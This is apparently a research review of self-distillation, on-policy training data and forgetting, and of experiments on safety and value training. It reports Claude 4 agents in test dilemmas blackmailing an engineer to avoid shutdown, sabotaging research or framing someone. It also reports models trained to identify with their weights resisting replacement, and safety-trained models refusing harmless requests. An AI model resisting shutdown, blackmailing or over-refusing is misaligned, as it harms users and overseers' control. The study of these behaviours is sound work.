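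Real solutions are more helpful than this, because much of what they contain follows from the question. A student can learn to count both of James's friends, since the problem mentions them, but it can't learn to guess which unexplained trick will work on the next olympiad problem. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that knowing more does not necessarily make a better teacher, because information about one problem may not carry over to a student without it. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) lists another documented failure, in which the teacher could not tell the student's correct solutions from its incorrect ones.

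OPSD, another live self-distillation method, improved Qwen3 models at mathematics using a teacher with reference solutions in its prompt. Kim and colleagues argue that the student was in effect learning from a more capable reasoner, because the teacher ran in Qwen's reasoning mode and the student did not. When they repeated this arrangement with Qwen3-1.7B, performance rose at first and then steadily declined. When both teacher and student used reasoning mode, performance declined from the start.

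*Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) builds a method on this diagnosis. It finds that the informed teacher's signal rewards tokens already implied by the solution and penalises those that mark deliberation, so it reverses the signal. On five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, this improved results by up to 11.5 points over both ordinary self-distillation and a standard form of reinforcement learning. If reversing the signal helps this much, the original signal must often have been harmful on these tasks.

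Expressing more doubt does not always help, though. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026), OPSD made models express more doubt as training went on, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found with SDPO. Wrong answers contained more words of doubt than correct ones, and a competing method achieved higher accuracy with fewer of them. Suppressing these words did cause harm in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but a count of words like "wait" and "maybe" evidently can't show whether a model is making a useful check or hesitating aimlessly.

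A more practical reply is to change what the teacher is given. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, cites relative losses of up to 17% in reasoning models and attributes them to the kind of information in the teacher's prompt, not to self-distillation itself. It ranks the bare final answer as the riskiest kind and describes plans as conveying the structure of a solution without its values. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) describes a method that learns how much of the reference reasoning to show the teacher. Uemura and Suzuki's proof that self-distillation protects old skills also gives plans some theoretical support, because it assumes a hint that lists only the real steps of an argument.

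## Measurements of what each kind of data makes a model forget

Yang and colleagues found that Llama-2 learned new skills about as well from its own rewrites of demonstrations as from the originals, but kept more of its old abilities when trained on the rewrites. Later researchers have measured this benefit more carefully, mostly by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the current model writes answers and learns from a score for each one, so its data is on-policy throughout training.

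### Gain and loss on one chart

Forgetting studies report a gain and a drop. The gain is the model's accuracy on the new task after training minus its accuracy before. The drop is the average fall in accuracy on a fixed set of older, unrelated tests, and it is negative if those scores improve.

Comparing two methods by a single run of each can be misleading, because almost any method forgets less if it trains less. If one method gains 20 points on the new task and loses 5 on older tests, while another gains 10 and loses 1, the second may forget less for the same gain or may just have stopped sooner. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, therefore trained dozens of models with each method, varying settings such as the learning rate and batch size. They plotted accuracy on the new task against the average on the older tests, then compared the best trade-offs each method could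 reach.

A score on an old test can also fall just because the model now formats its answers differently. To check for this, the researchers compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, on a scale where 1 means no change. At similar accuracy on the new task, models trained with RL scored 0.94 and models trained with SFT scored 0.56, so SFT had evidently changed more than the format.

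### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry or tool use and tested it on six older benchmarks. With RL, scores on those benchmarks barely changed as the model improved at the new task. With SFT, the model forgot substantially more as it improved, especially in maths. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off when they learned chemistry through SFT. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry, so these experiments compare a model's own text with another model's, not with a person's.

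The best predictor of forgetting was KL(original‖trained), averaged over prompts from the new task. It is large when the trained model gives little probability to answers the original model would have written. In the James example, a model that fully adopted the human solvers' choice of verbs would diverge from the original by 0.48 nats at that word, even if its arithmetic didn't change.

Because RL on language models takes a lot of compute, they studied this relationship in a small image network. They first trained the network to tell odd from even handwritten digits and to classify pictures of clothing. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different labellings were fully correct. One SFT set labelled every even digit "0"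 and every odd digit "1". Another used "0" or "4" for even digits and "1" or "5" for odd ones. RL rewarded any correct label.

The SFT datasets had different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but all the results fell on a single curve when forgetting was plotted against KL divergence. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

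Two more experiments with the small network tested whether the algorithm or the distribution matters. In the first, the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions. The network forgot less after SFT on these labels than after RL. Suppose the original network spreads its prediction evenly over the five even digits. That prediction is already correct, so the ideal labels would not change it. Training the network to give "0" a probability of 0.96 and the other four 0.01 each would move the prediction 2.08 nats without improving accuracy. In the second experiment, SFT on labels from a network trained with RL matched RL's trade-off. SFT therefore doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL, and text from another source can be safe if it is close enough to what the model would have written.

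Nobody can calculate the ideal answers for a language model, but sampling from the current model and filtering the results approximates them, as the theory of filtering predicts. In the chemistry task, SFT on the current model's correct answers, resampled throughout training, preserved old abilities about as well as full RL. An offline method that also learned from wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as ordinary SFT. The protection therefore came from on-policy data, not from the use of wrong answers. The paper does not explain why moving away from the original model on one task damages others, and it does not test the largest models.

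### Which part of reinforcement learning protects old abilities

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, removed parts of RL one at a time. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on instruction-following, general knowledge or Countdown puzzles. The older tests were the two tasks the model had not trained on, plus a maths test and two safety tests. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the answers for SFT, and a checker removed the incorrect ones. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, while REINFORCE does not. Each cell gives the gain and then the drop, in percentage points.

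| Model and method | Instructions | General knowledge | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
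| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT taught instruction-following best, but it caused more forgetting than either RL method on every task. SFT on Countdown reduced Llama's win rate against GPT-4 in a conversation test from 41.6% to zero, while after RL it was 42.0%.

REINFORCE often learned less than GRPO but also forgot little, so GRPO's relative scoring is not what protects old abilities. Removing RL's usual penalty for moving away from the original model also made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction-following. This leaves on-policy data as the main protection.

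But training on a model's own wording did not reliably prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues also sampled answers from each model once, before training, and used the correct ones for SFT. When Llama-3.2-1B learned general knowledge, it lost 34.6 points on the older tests with its own answers and 28.9 with the 70B model's. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 and 11.9. For instruction-following, the models' own answers caused less forgetting: Llama lost 6.9 points with its own answers and 26.2 with the 70B model's, while Qwen lost 3.0 and 6.2. Neither model ever lost more than 1.6 points with GRPO. When the researchers instead had Qwen models write new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT reached its usual accuracy with little or no forgetting.

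The proof that filtered samples stay closest to the model applies to the distribution that training aims for. A fixed sample of at most five answers per prompt only roughly approximates that distribution, and a model trained hard on it can drift far from where it started. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting from the fixed answers, but the model was then less accurate than at the higher rate, even with more epochs.

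These results also weaken the link between KL divergence and forgetting. Training Llama on its own general-knowledge answers produced a lower KL divergence than training it on the 70B model's answers (39.3 against 48.4), but made it forget more. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52.

### An assistant trained on company documents

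Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) covers a more practical case. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on them. The model already followed instructions well. The table gives scores on questions about the documents and on IFEval, a standard test of instruction-following.

| Model | Company knowledge | Instruction-following |
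|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat data consisted of Qwen3-8B's own replies to general prompts, which preserved its chat abilities better than replies from the larger Qwen3-32B did. But no proportion of chat data fully preserved instruction-following, and neither did training only a small set of added weights.

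Thinking Machines then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher. The damaged model replied to general chat prompts, and the teacher scored every token of the replies. This raised the instruction-following score from 79% to 83%, close to the original model's 85%. The knowledge score also rose, from 36% to 41%, although this stage used no company documents. Thinking Machines attributes that gain to better chat abilities helping the model answer questions.

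The experiment shows that a model can repair damage by learning from its earlier self, but not that the documents would have done less damage in the model's own words. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested that idea by having four models reword documents before SFT. Training on synthetic news stories lowered Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score from 80.7% to 65.8% with the originals and to 63.9% with its own rewordings. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 85.5% to 75.5% with the originals and to 49.9% with its rewordings. The rewordings still stated facts that the models would not have produced unprompted, which may be why rewording helped so little.

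SFT can damage a model even when the training text contains nothing new. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered replies, which on average should not change the model, and instruction-following got worse at every practical learning rate. The company suggests this happens because each batch is a finite sample that differs slightly from the model's true distribution. Training on the batch changes the model a little, so the stored replies are no longer on-policy. In on-policy distillation, the teacher stays fixed, and training keeps moving the model back toward it.

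Some results with replayed text are more encouraging. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that mixing the original model's own samples into fine-tuning eliminated forgetting. It also found that forgetting depends on model capacity, the amount of data and the learning rates used in pretraining and fine-tuning, so the same remedy could fall short in other settings.

### When the learning rate matters more than the author

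RL and SFT differ in the loss and the source of feedback as well as in who writes the training text. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied only who wrote the text. In their main experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Llama student learned from an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher on medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks. Either the student or the teacher wrote the text, and in both cases the student learned to match the teacher's full set of token probabilities.

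At the lower of two learning rates, the average score on seven older tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of who wrote the training text. In a finer comparison of learning rates on an arithmetic task, training on the teacher's text nearly always caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's. With forward KL, accuracy on the new task was almost as high at the lower rate as at the higher one, so most of the forgetting at the higher rate was avoidable.

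This is hard to reconcile with the idea that on-policy sampling alone protects a model. *RL's Razor* also varied the learning rate and still found a large gap, but its SFT models had to copy the exact words of unrelated models. The student in Piskorz and colleagues' experiments learned from a teacher in its own family, whose probabilities gave credit to alternative words. That difference may explain much of the disagreement, and it fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that reference text does less harm when the student matches full probabilities. However, Piskorz and colleagues' students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones. The one clear advantage of on-policy text was better performance on harder versions of the arithmetic task.

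Theory also suggests caution in using KL divergence to predict forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence measured on an old task's text limits the loss on that task. Staying close to the original model on the new task gives similar protection only if the new data is similar enough to the old. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between KL divergence on the new documents and forgetting ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, depending on the model, the documents and the test. A developer who monitors only the new task could therefore miss serious forgetting on old ones.

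### A mixture that forgot least

On-policy data is not always the safest choice, even in self-distillation. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) let the teacher write some of the training text. As in SDFT, the teacher is the same model as the student, with extra information in its prompt. The student writes each token unless the two models' predictions for it differ by more than a set threshold, in which case the teacher writes it. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities at every token, whichever model wrote it. In one experiment, the teacher wrote up to 43% of the tokens early in training and between 1% and 5% by the end.

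The argument for this mixture is that the teacher often provides little correction once the student's answer has moved away from the relevant facts. If the student begins a generic answer about a company's marketing team, the teacher mostly predicts the same generic text that follows, even though the teacher's prompt names the team's leader. Having the teacher generate a few words early in the answer brings it back to the facts the student needs to learn.

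The researchers tested forgetting in November 2026 by teaching Qwen2.5-7B chemistry. The last column leaves instruction-following out of the average over six older tests.

| Training | Chemistry | Instruction-following | Change over six older tests | Change without instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 72.9% | – | – |
| SFT on the teacher's text | 65.0% | 47.0% | −6.64 | −2.8 |
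| On-policy self-distillation | 71.0% | 49.5% | −4.47 | −0.7 |
| Mixed text | 73.5% | 66.8% | −1.38 | −0.5 |

The mixture learned the most chemistry and forgot the least. But nearly all of its advantage over on-policy training came from instruction-following, and the two were almost equal on the other five tests. On-policy training lost 23 points of instruction-following, almost as many as SFT. It outperformed SFT mainly on the other tests, especially programming.

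The difference between methods also depends on the model. Talaei and colleagues first ran the forgetting test on Qwen3-4B and found little difference, with all scores staying close to the original model's. They suspect that Qwen3's developers had trained it heavily for these benchmarks. The Qwen2.5-7B results come from sampling answers repeatedly after a single training run, so they may partly reflect luck in that run. The SFT text is also unusual because the same model wrote it with help in its prompt. Text written by a person might have caused more forgetting.

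### Learning a rule that contradicts an old one

In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) measured acquisition (the gain on a new task) separately from retention (the change on five general benchmarks). The teacher was again the same model as the student, with a reference answer in its prompt. Across 1,200 runs in September 2026, they varied who wrote the training text, how quickly the teacher followed the student, and the direction of the KL divergence.

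Three of their tasks refined something the model already did, while the other two contradicted what it had learned. In one of those two, all numbers were in base nine, though the prompt didn't mention this, so the correct answer to (153 − 140) + (−3 − (−2 − (−8))) was 3 instead of 4. In the other, the compass directions were rotated by 90 degrees.

Whether the student or the teacher wrote the text made little difference on the ordinary tasks. On the contradictory tasks, the teacher's text added a median of 8 points of acquisition, while the median difference in retention was under one point. A student that always works in base ten seldom starts a base-nine calculation, so it gets few corrections partway through one unless the teacher's text provides the calculation.

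The runs also help explain why Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that a teacher should follow the student, while Kim and colleagues found that it should stay fixed. Acquisition rose as the teacher followed the student more quickly, up to a point, and then fell. The best speed depended on the task and model, so both findings can be right for the speeds and tasks each group used.

Ordinary SFT on the reference answers had the highest acquisition on most tasks, but on those tasks it reduced retention by 3 to 21 points. Most versions of self-distillation retained more than SFT at the same level of acquisition. SFT may still be the better choice for a developer who cares only about the new behaviour, and ranking the methods by forgetting alone would hide this.

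### Values as earlier behaviour

Later training can also erase a model's values, in the sense of how it has learned to behave. For this reason, *Retaining by Doing* included safety tests among its measures of forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) warns that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safe behaviour. A possible remedy is to add more safety examples to the new data, but *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that too many make a model refuse harmless requests.

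Values may be more fragile than general knowledge because developers add many of them late in training. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the more a skill had improved after pretraining, the more it tended to decline after SFT on new documents. The correlations for the four models were 0.56, 0.83, 0.94 and 0.98. In Qwen2.5-7B, post-training had raised instruction-following from 57.2% to 80.7%, and SFT on the news stories removed almost two-thirds of that gain. Scores on hard science questions, which post-training had barely changed, fell by less than two points. The study did not test values, but if a developer has trained a model to be honest or careful, those habits would probably fade more easily than science knowledge, as instruction-following did.

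Staying close to the original model preserves both good and bad behaviour. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of its answers and training halves this to 5%. That change requires a KL(original‖trained) of at least 0.02 nats. If the model instead starts out flattering in 95% of its answers, reducing the rate to 5% requires at least 2.65 nats, over a hundred times as much. A method that avoids large shifts from the original model will make the first change easily but hinder the second, even though the second matters more.

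Piskorz and colleagues found this kind of resistance when they tested a harmless habit. They told the teacher to reason in Spanish, and students trained with most methods switched almost completely to Spanish, but students that wrote their own text and learned through reverse KL mostly kept answering in English. This resistance is useful if the teacher's language is an accident of the training set-up, but not if the developer wants the student to learn it.

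The base-nine results suggest a way to change a model's entrenched habit without causing much extra forgetting. A developer could put a human-written example in the model's prompt, let the model write the whole answer, and train on that text instead of on answers it writes without the example. However, a rule of arithmetic is much simpler than a value, so the results may not carry over to teaching values. The method also works only if the example changes what the model writes.

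Restoring an earlier model's behavior, like staying close to it, can preserve its faults. Thinking Machines used the original model to score the damaged one on how closely it matched the original's replies, and did not separately test whether those replies were good. If the original had flattered its users, distillation would have restored the flattery along with the instruction-following.

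## Experiments on training safety and values

Training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests often makes it safer but worse at maths and science, a loss that researchers call the "safety tax". Models tend to forget less when they train on text similar to what they would write themselves, so training on refusals in the model's own words should reduce this loss.

### Refusals in the model's own words

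Lee and colleagues, whose theory of filtering predicts this, tested it with their method, ThinkSafe. They add an instruction to refuse to each harmful prompt, along with a warning that the prompt is harmful, and the model reasons about the request before refusing. They remove the instruction before training. The model answers harmless prompts without any added instruction. They then use Llama Guard 3, a separate model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, to discard the unsafe ones. The model being trained writes all its reasoning and answers once, before training.

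The rival methods get their training data from other sources. SafeChain trains on 40,000 answers by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. STAR-1 trains on 1,000 examples, which a larger model wrote using safety policies as a guide and a judge model then selected. DirectRefusal trains on existing refusals, with the same line of reasoning placed before each one. The table gives percentages for two small versions of Qwen3. "Harmful" is the average share of harmful answers on three safety tests, "over-refusal" is the share of safe but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model refused, and "reasoning" is average accuracy on four maths and science tests.

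| Training text | 0.6B harmful | 0.6B over-refusal | 0.6B reasoning | 1.7B harmful | 1.7B over-refusal | 1.7B reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 5.2 | 45.0 | 46.6 | 1.2 | 64.9 |
| Fixed refusals (DirectRefusal) | 30.7 | 83.6 | 40.6 | 26.7 | 61.6 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1's answers (SafeChain) | 60.4 | 0.0 | 39.9 | 49.6 | 1.6 | 60.9 |
| A larger model's selected answers (STAR-1) | 48.4 | 22.4 | 41.7 | 30.6 | 10.8 | 65.0 |
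| The model's own answers (ThinkSafe) | 37.4 | 6.4 | 44.0 | 22.5 | 2.0 | 64.4 |

Training each model on its own answers cut harmful answers by 40% in the smaller model and by half in the larger one, and lowered each model's reasoning score by a point or less. Training the smaller model on the teachers' text lowered its reasoning score by three to five points.

But a teacher's text did not always harm reasoning. STAR-1 left the 1.7B model's reasoning intact, even though its examples had a perplexity of 7.35 under that model, compared with 1.55 for the model's own answers. With the 8B version of Qwen3, every method that used a teacher's text raised reasoning scores by more than two points, and so did ThinkSafe. Scores fell again at 14 and 32 billion parameters, by about three points with SafeChain and less than half a point with ThinkSafe. Unfamiliar text is evidently a risk to reasoning, but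 a small amount of it can be harmless.

The rows of the table differ in more than who wrote the text. SafeChain and ThinkSafe use the same prompts, but only ThinkSafe adds the instruction to refuse, and STAR-1 has far fewer examples. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner test in which two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, each produced data with the ThinkSafe instruction and then trained on the other's data. Qwen's reasoning score fell 22.6 points to about 42%, well below the 54% that the DeepSeek model scored before training, so Qwen did not just drop to its teacher's level. The DeepSeek model's reasoning also got worse, even though its teacher was the better reasoner.

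In the same exchange, the DeepSeek model improved by 14.3 points on the average of the three harm tests and over-refusal when trained on Qwen's data, but by only 8.0 when trained on its own. Qwen's refusals thus improved its safety more, although its own better preserved what it already knew. Studies of forgetting found the same division when they measured new and old skills separately.

The model's own text was also not useful without the instruction to refuse. On Qwen3-8B, the researchers sampled five ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. Training on those answers slightly worsened the safety average, from 19.6% to 21.3% (lower is better), while ThinkSafe reduced it to 4.5%. The filter explains this, because it selected requests that the model already handled well. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has a 3% chance of passing,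 while one that it answers safely 95% of the time has a 77% chance.

The reasoning inside the refusals matters too. When Lee and colleagues deleted it but kept the reasoning in the harmless answers, the safety average of the 7B DeepSeek model rose from 29.5% to 44.4%, and Qwen3-4B's score on the reasoning tests fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. They suspect that training a model to reason before only some answers weakens its habit of reasoning, though the experiment can't confirm that.

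Fresh sampling during training added little. On Qwen3-0.6B, on-policy self-distillation with the warning in the teacher's prompt reached a safety average of 28.9% (lower is safer) and a reasoning score of 45.7%, against 29.7% and 44.0% for ThinkSafe, but took 37 hours instead of three. Reinforcement learning with a safety reward took 21 hours and was less safe, at 37.0%. Keeping the fixed data and training the model to match its original token probabilities on the harmless answers improved on both ThinkSafe scores, reaching 26.4% and 45.5% in about three and a half hours.

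Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training text and judged the harmful answers, a weakness in the design because a model could have learned to produce answers that Llama Guard 3 rates as safe, whether or not they are. This is unlikely, since replacing the filter with WildGuard, a different classifier, gave nearly the same scores. However, harmful text that both classifiers miss would still end up in the training data.

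### Learning where to stop refusing

A model trained only on refusals can learn to refuse most safe requests too, even if it wrote the refusals itself. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for manipulative political content while still answering ordinary questions about politics. They followed ThinkSafe's recipe, but the first attempt produced no usable refusal for 20% of the prompts. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions reduced that to 0.2%. After training on the resulting refusals, the model refused 85% of the manipulative requests, up from 9%, and its harmful answers on general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of safe prompts, up from 2%.

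The remedy is to mix in answers to harmless prompts, and the results depended on where those answers came from. Qwen refused 15.2% of safe prompts when the mix included 5,000 answers from SafeChain, and 5.2% when it included Qwen's own answers to almost exactly the same prompts. With a second set of refusals, the figures were 25.2% and 4.4%. The test has only 250 prompts, so the first difference is 38 refusals against 13. Using the model's own answers also made it slightly more likely to give harmful answers.

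On this part of the data, training only kept the model's prediction at each token close to the original model's, so the model did not learn to copy either set of answers. The text determined where in the space of possible answers this constraint applied, and a model's own answers cover the parts it will actually reach. The result therefore suggests an effect of distribution mismatch rather than a special quality of the phrasing. The evidence is not conclusive, because a classifier had checked the model's own answers and nobody had rechecked SafeChain's.

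López-Ávila and colleagues also wrote pairs of prompts on the same topic, one asking for manipulation and the other harmless. When the training data also included the model's answers to the harmless prompts, wrongful refusals on new pairs fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, and correct refusals fell from 91.9% to 87.7%.

Some over-refusal comes from how the refusals in the training data are written. Most begin with a stock statement such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then give a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, took 256 refusals from an existing safety dataset and had Llama-3.3-70B edit them into versions with both parts or only one. They trained base models on each version together with 1,024 ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with. Higher is better for the safe prompts, which come from two tests,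 and worse for the harmful ones.

| Form of the refusals | Safe prompts, XSTest | Safe prompts, OKTest | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and reason | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Statement only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| Reason only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 44 | 46 | 2 | 4 |
| One of 15 varied statements, and reason | 55 | 55 | 2 | 2 |

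A model trained on statements and reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The polite opening in the fourth row did nearly as much damage as a refusal, even though it refuses nothing, so repetition must be a large part of the problem. Kim and Kim argue that a fixed phrase becomes attached to surface features of the prompt. To test this, they added the refusal statement only where the training prompt contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, such as how to shoot a good photo. Models trained with the statement attached to other words answered at least 88% of the same questions. Training on reasons that named the requested act also led to answers for 80% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 66% for general reasons.

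The same model edited every version, so authorship can't explain these differences. Variety in wording, rather than who wrote the text, may also explain some of the other results. DirectRefusal, which repeats the same fixed reasoning, produced the worst over-refusal in Lee and colleagues' comparison. Refusals that a model samples separately for each prompt will usually vary more than refusals from a template, whoever wrote the template, but people can also vary their wording if asked.

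### Better answers from the same model

Refusing is a simple behaviour, and a classifier can usually recognise it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic worked on a harder case in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). When Claude 4 models acted as agents in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured how often models misbehaved in three kinds of scenario, designed to tempt them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time.

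They first tried training on the right behaviour. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios with temptations very like those in the test, and a judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted. Despite this similarity, SFT on the transcripts reduced the rate only to 15%. Filtering with the model that scores answers in Anthropic's ordinary preference training was even less effective.

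Next, the researchers changed the instructions the assistant followed when it wrote the answers. In the most effective version, they told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, reject deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave the final decision to people. They removed these instructions before training. The misalignment rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when they almost tripled the amount of data. The results were similar when they cut all the datasets to 8,000 transcripts.

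Two excerpts suggest that the added instructions led to much fuller reasons. In one from the ordinary set, an assistant that inspects damaged ships describes its goals and a rival system's failings, then says briefly that it will not engage in sabotage. In one from the set with added instructions, an assistant considers whether changing performance data would falsify records, what the rules require, and how it could object through proper channels. Both assistants behave well, but Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model learned more from the reasons than from the actions. The instructions may also have changed the answers in other ways, such as their length, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

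Claude wrote both sets of answers, but the generic on-policy ones, which had passed a filter for good behaviour, did far worse than those written with better guidance. ThinkSafe's instruction to refuse played a similar role. Kim, Luo and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics, where extra help in the prompt made a model's own answers worse as training text. In all three cases, the quality of the supervision depended more on the prompt than on the author.

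The prompt paired with an answer in training can also matter. In one variant, the researchers trained a model on well-behaved answers preceded by an instruction to stop at nothing. It misbehaved less than a model trained on the same kind of answer without the instruction, presumably because it had learned to behave well under pressure to do otherwise.

### Advice instead of temptation

Training on close copies of a test can improve the test result while changing little else. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma and asks for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more freely without human approval, because attackers move faster than the staff. Claude declines to name a threshold. It asks whether anyone has fixed the causes of an earlier blackout, and suggests allowing quick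 automatic action only where it is easy to reverse.

Three million tokens of such advice reduced misalignment as much as 85 million tokens of the trap scenarios did. Claude drafted and revised each prompt, then drafted an answer with an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. A fresh instance of Claude then read the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without the prompt revision, the misalignment rate rose from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite, it rose to 19%, almost as high as with no training.

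That last figure is surprising because the unrevised answers already came from a prompt with extra guidance, and similar guidance had been enough for the trap scenarios. The post doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps most of Claude's first drafts were sensible advice it would have given without the guidance, leaving the student little to learn.

Whether the rewritten answers count as the model's "own phrasings" depends on the definition. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training data and was then trained on it. But it rewrote the answers with the constitution in its context, and would have been unlikely to produce them otherwise. They are therefore off-policy, and probably less like its usual output than the drafts, which had so little effect as training data. The post does not report the rewritten answers' perplexity. Neither the main text nor the appendix includes an arm with human-written answers,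 so the post can't show whether an ethicist's answers to the same questions would have worked better or worse than Claude's.

Training on the advice did generalise, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated audit, ahead of models trained on far more of the trap scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

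### Values without demonstrations

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text that does not demonstrate answers. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents that discuss the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. The researchers trained a base model on these, then on ordinary chats. When the collection was large and carefully built, the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail or the other traps. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

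When the researchers turned the same documents into questions and answers, the model learned the constitution's contents less well. They suggest that from a chat answer full of new facts, the model may learn both that the facts are true and that the assistant makes things up. Pretraining, by contrast, has accustomed the model to learning facts from documents. If this is right, the best format for a text depends on what it has to teach, and demonstrations alone, whoever words them, may not be enough to teach a value that rests on new knowledge. The models' learning was still incomplete, since they gave different answers about what Claude believes and what "you" believe.

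Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, found a similar effect with even plainer text. They trained five open models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or its current running process, after removing every example that expressed a preference, an intention or a value. Models that learned to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace the weights and delete every copy. Each model wrote the reasoning for its own training examples, because training with blank reasoning would have damaged its ability to reason. Hao and Ho used self-written reasoning as a precaution and did not compare it with reasoning from another source.

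### A character from two authors

The Claude experiments used a private model and private data. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete method for giving an open model a character. They tried it with 11 characters on three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). Some characters have a distinctive style, such as sarcastic or poetic. Others involve values, such as a loving character, another that puts human flourishing first, and a malicious one for research on misuse.

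People, another model and the model being trained each write part of the data. For each character, people write a constitution with about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter", and a few relevant prompts for each statement. A language model then generates more prompts, and models write all the answers.

GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model, answers the prompts with the constitution in its context. The student answers the same prompts without the constitution. The student then learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. GLM's answer is always preferred, so at this stage the student's own wording is the rejected example.

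In the second stage, the student writes all the training text. With the constitution in its prompt, it writes 10,000 reflections on itself, such as letters to an earlier version of itself or an encyclopedia entry about its character. It also holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The student is then trained on this text with SFT, without the constitution. In one reflection, a Llama model with a relaxed character wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Maiya and colleagues wanted the model to fill in details that the constitution leaves open. They also cite earlier findings that a model can take on a character from seemingly irrelevant text if a model from the same pretrained checkpoint wrote it.

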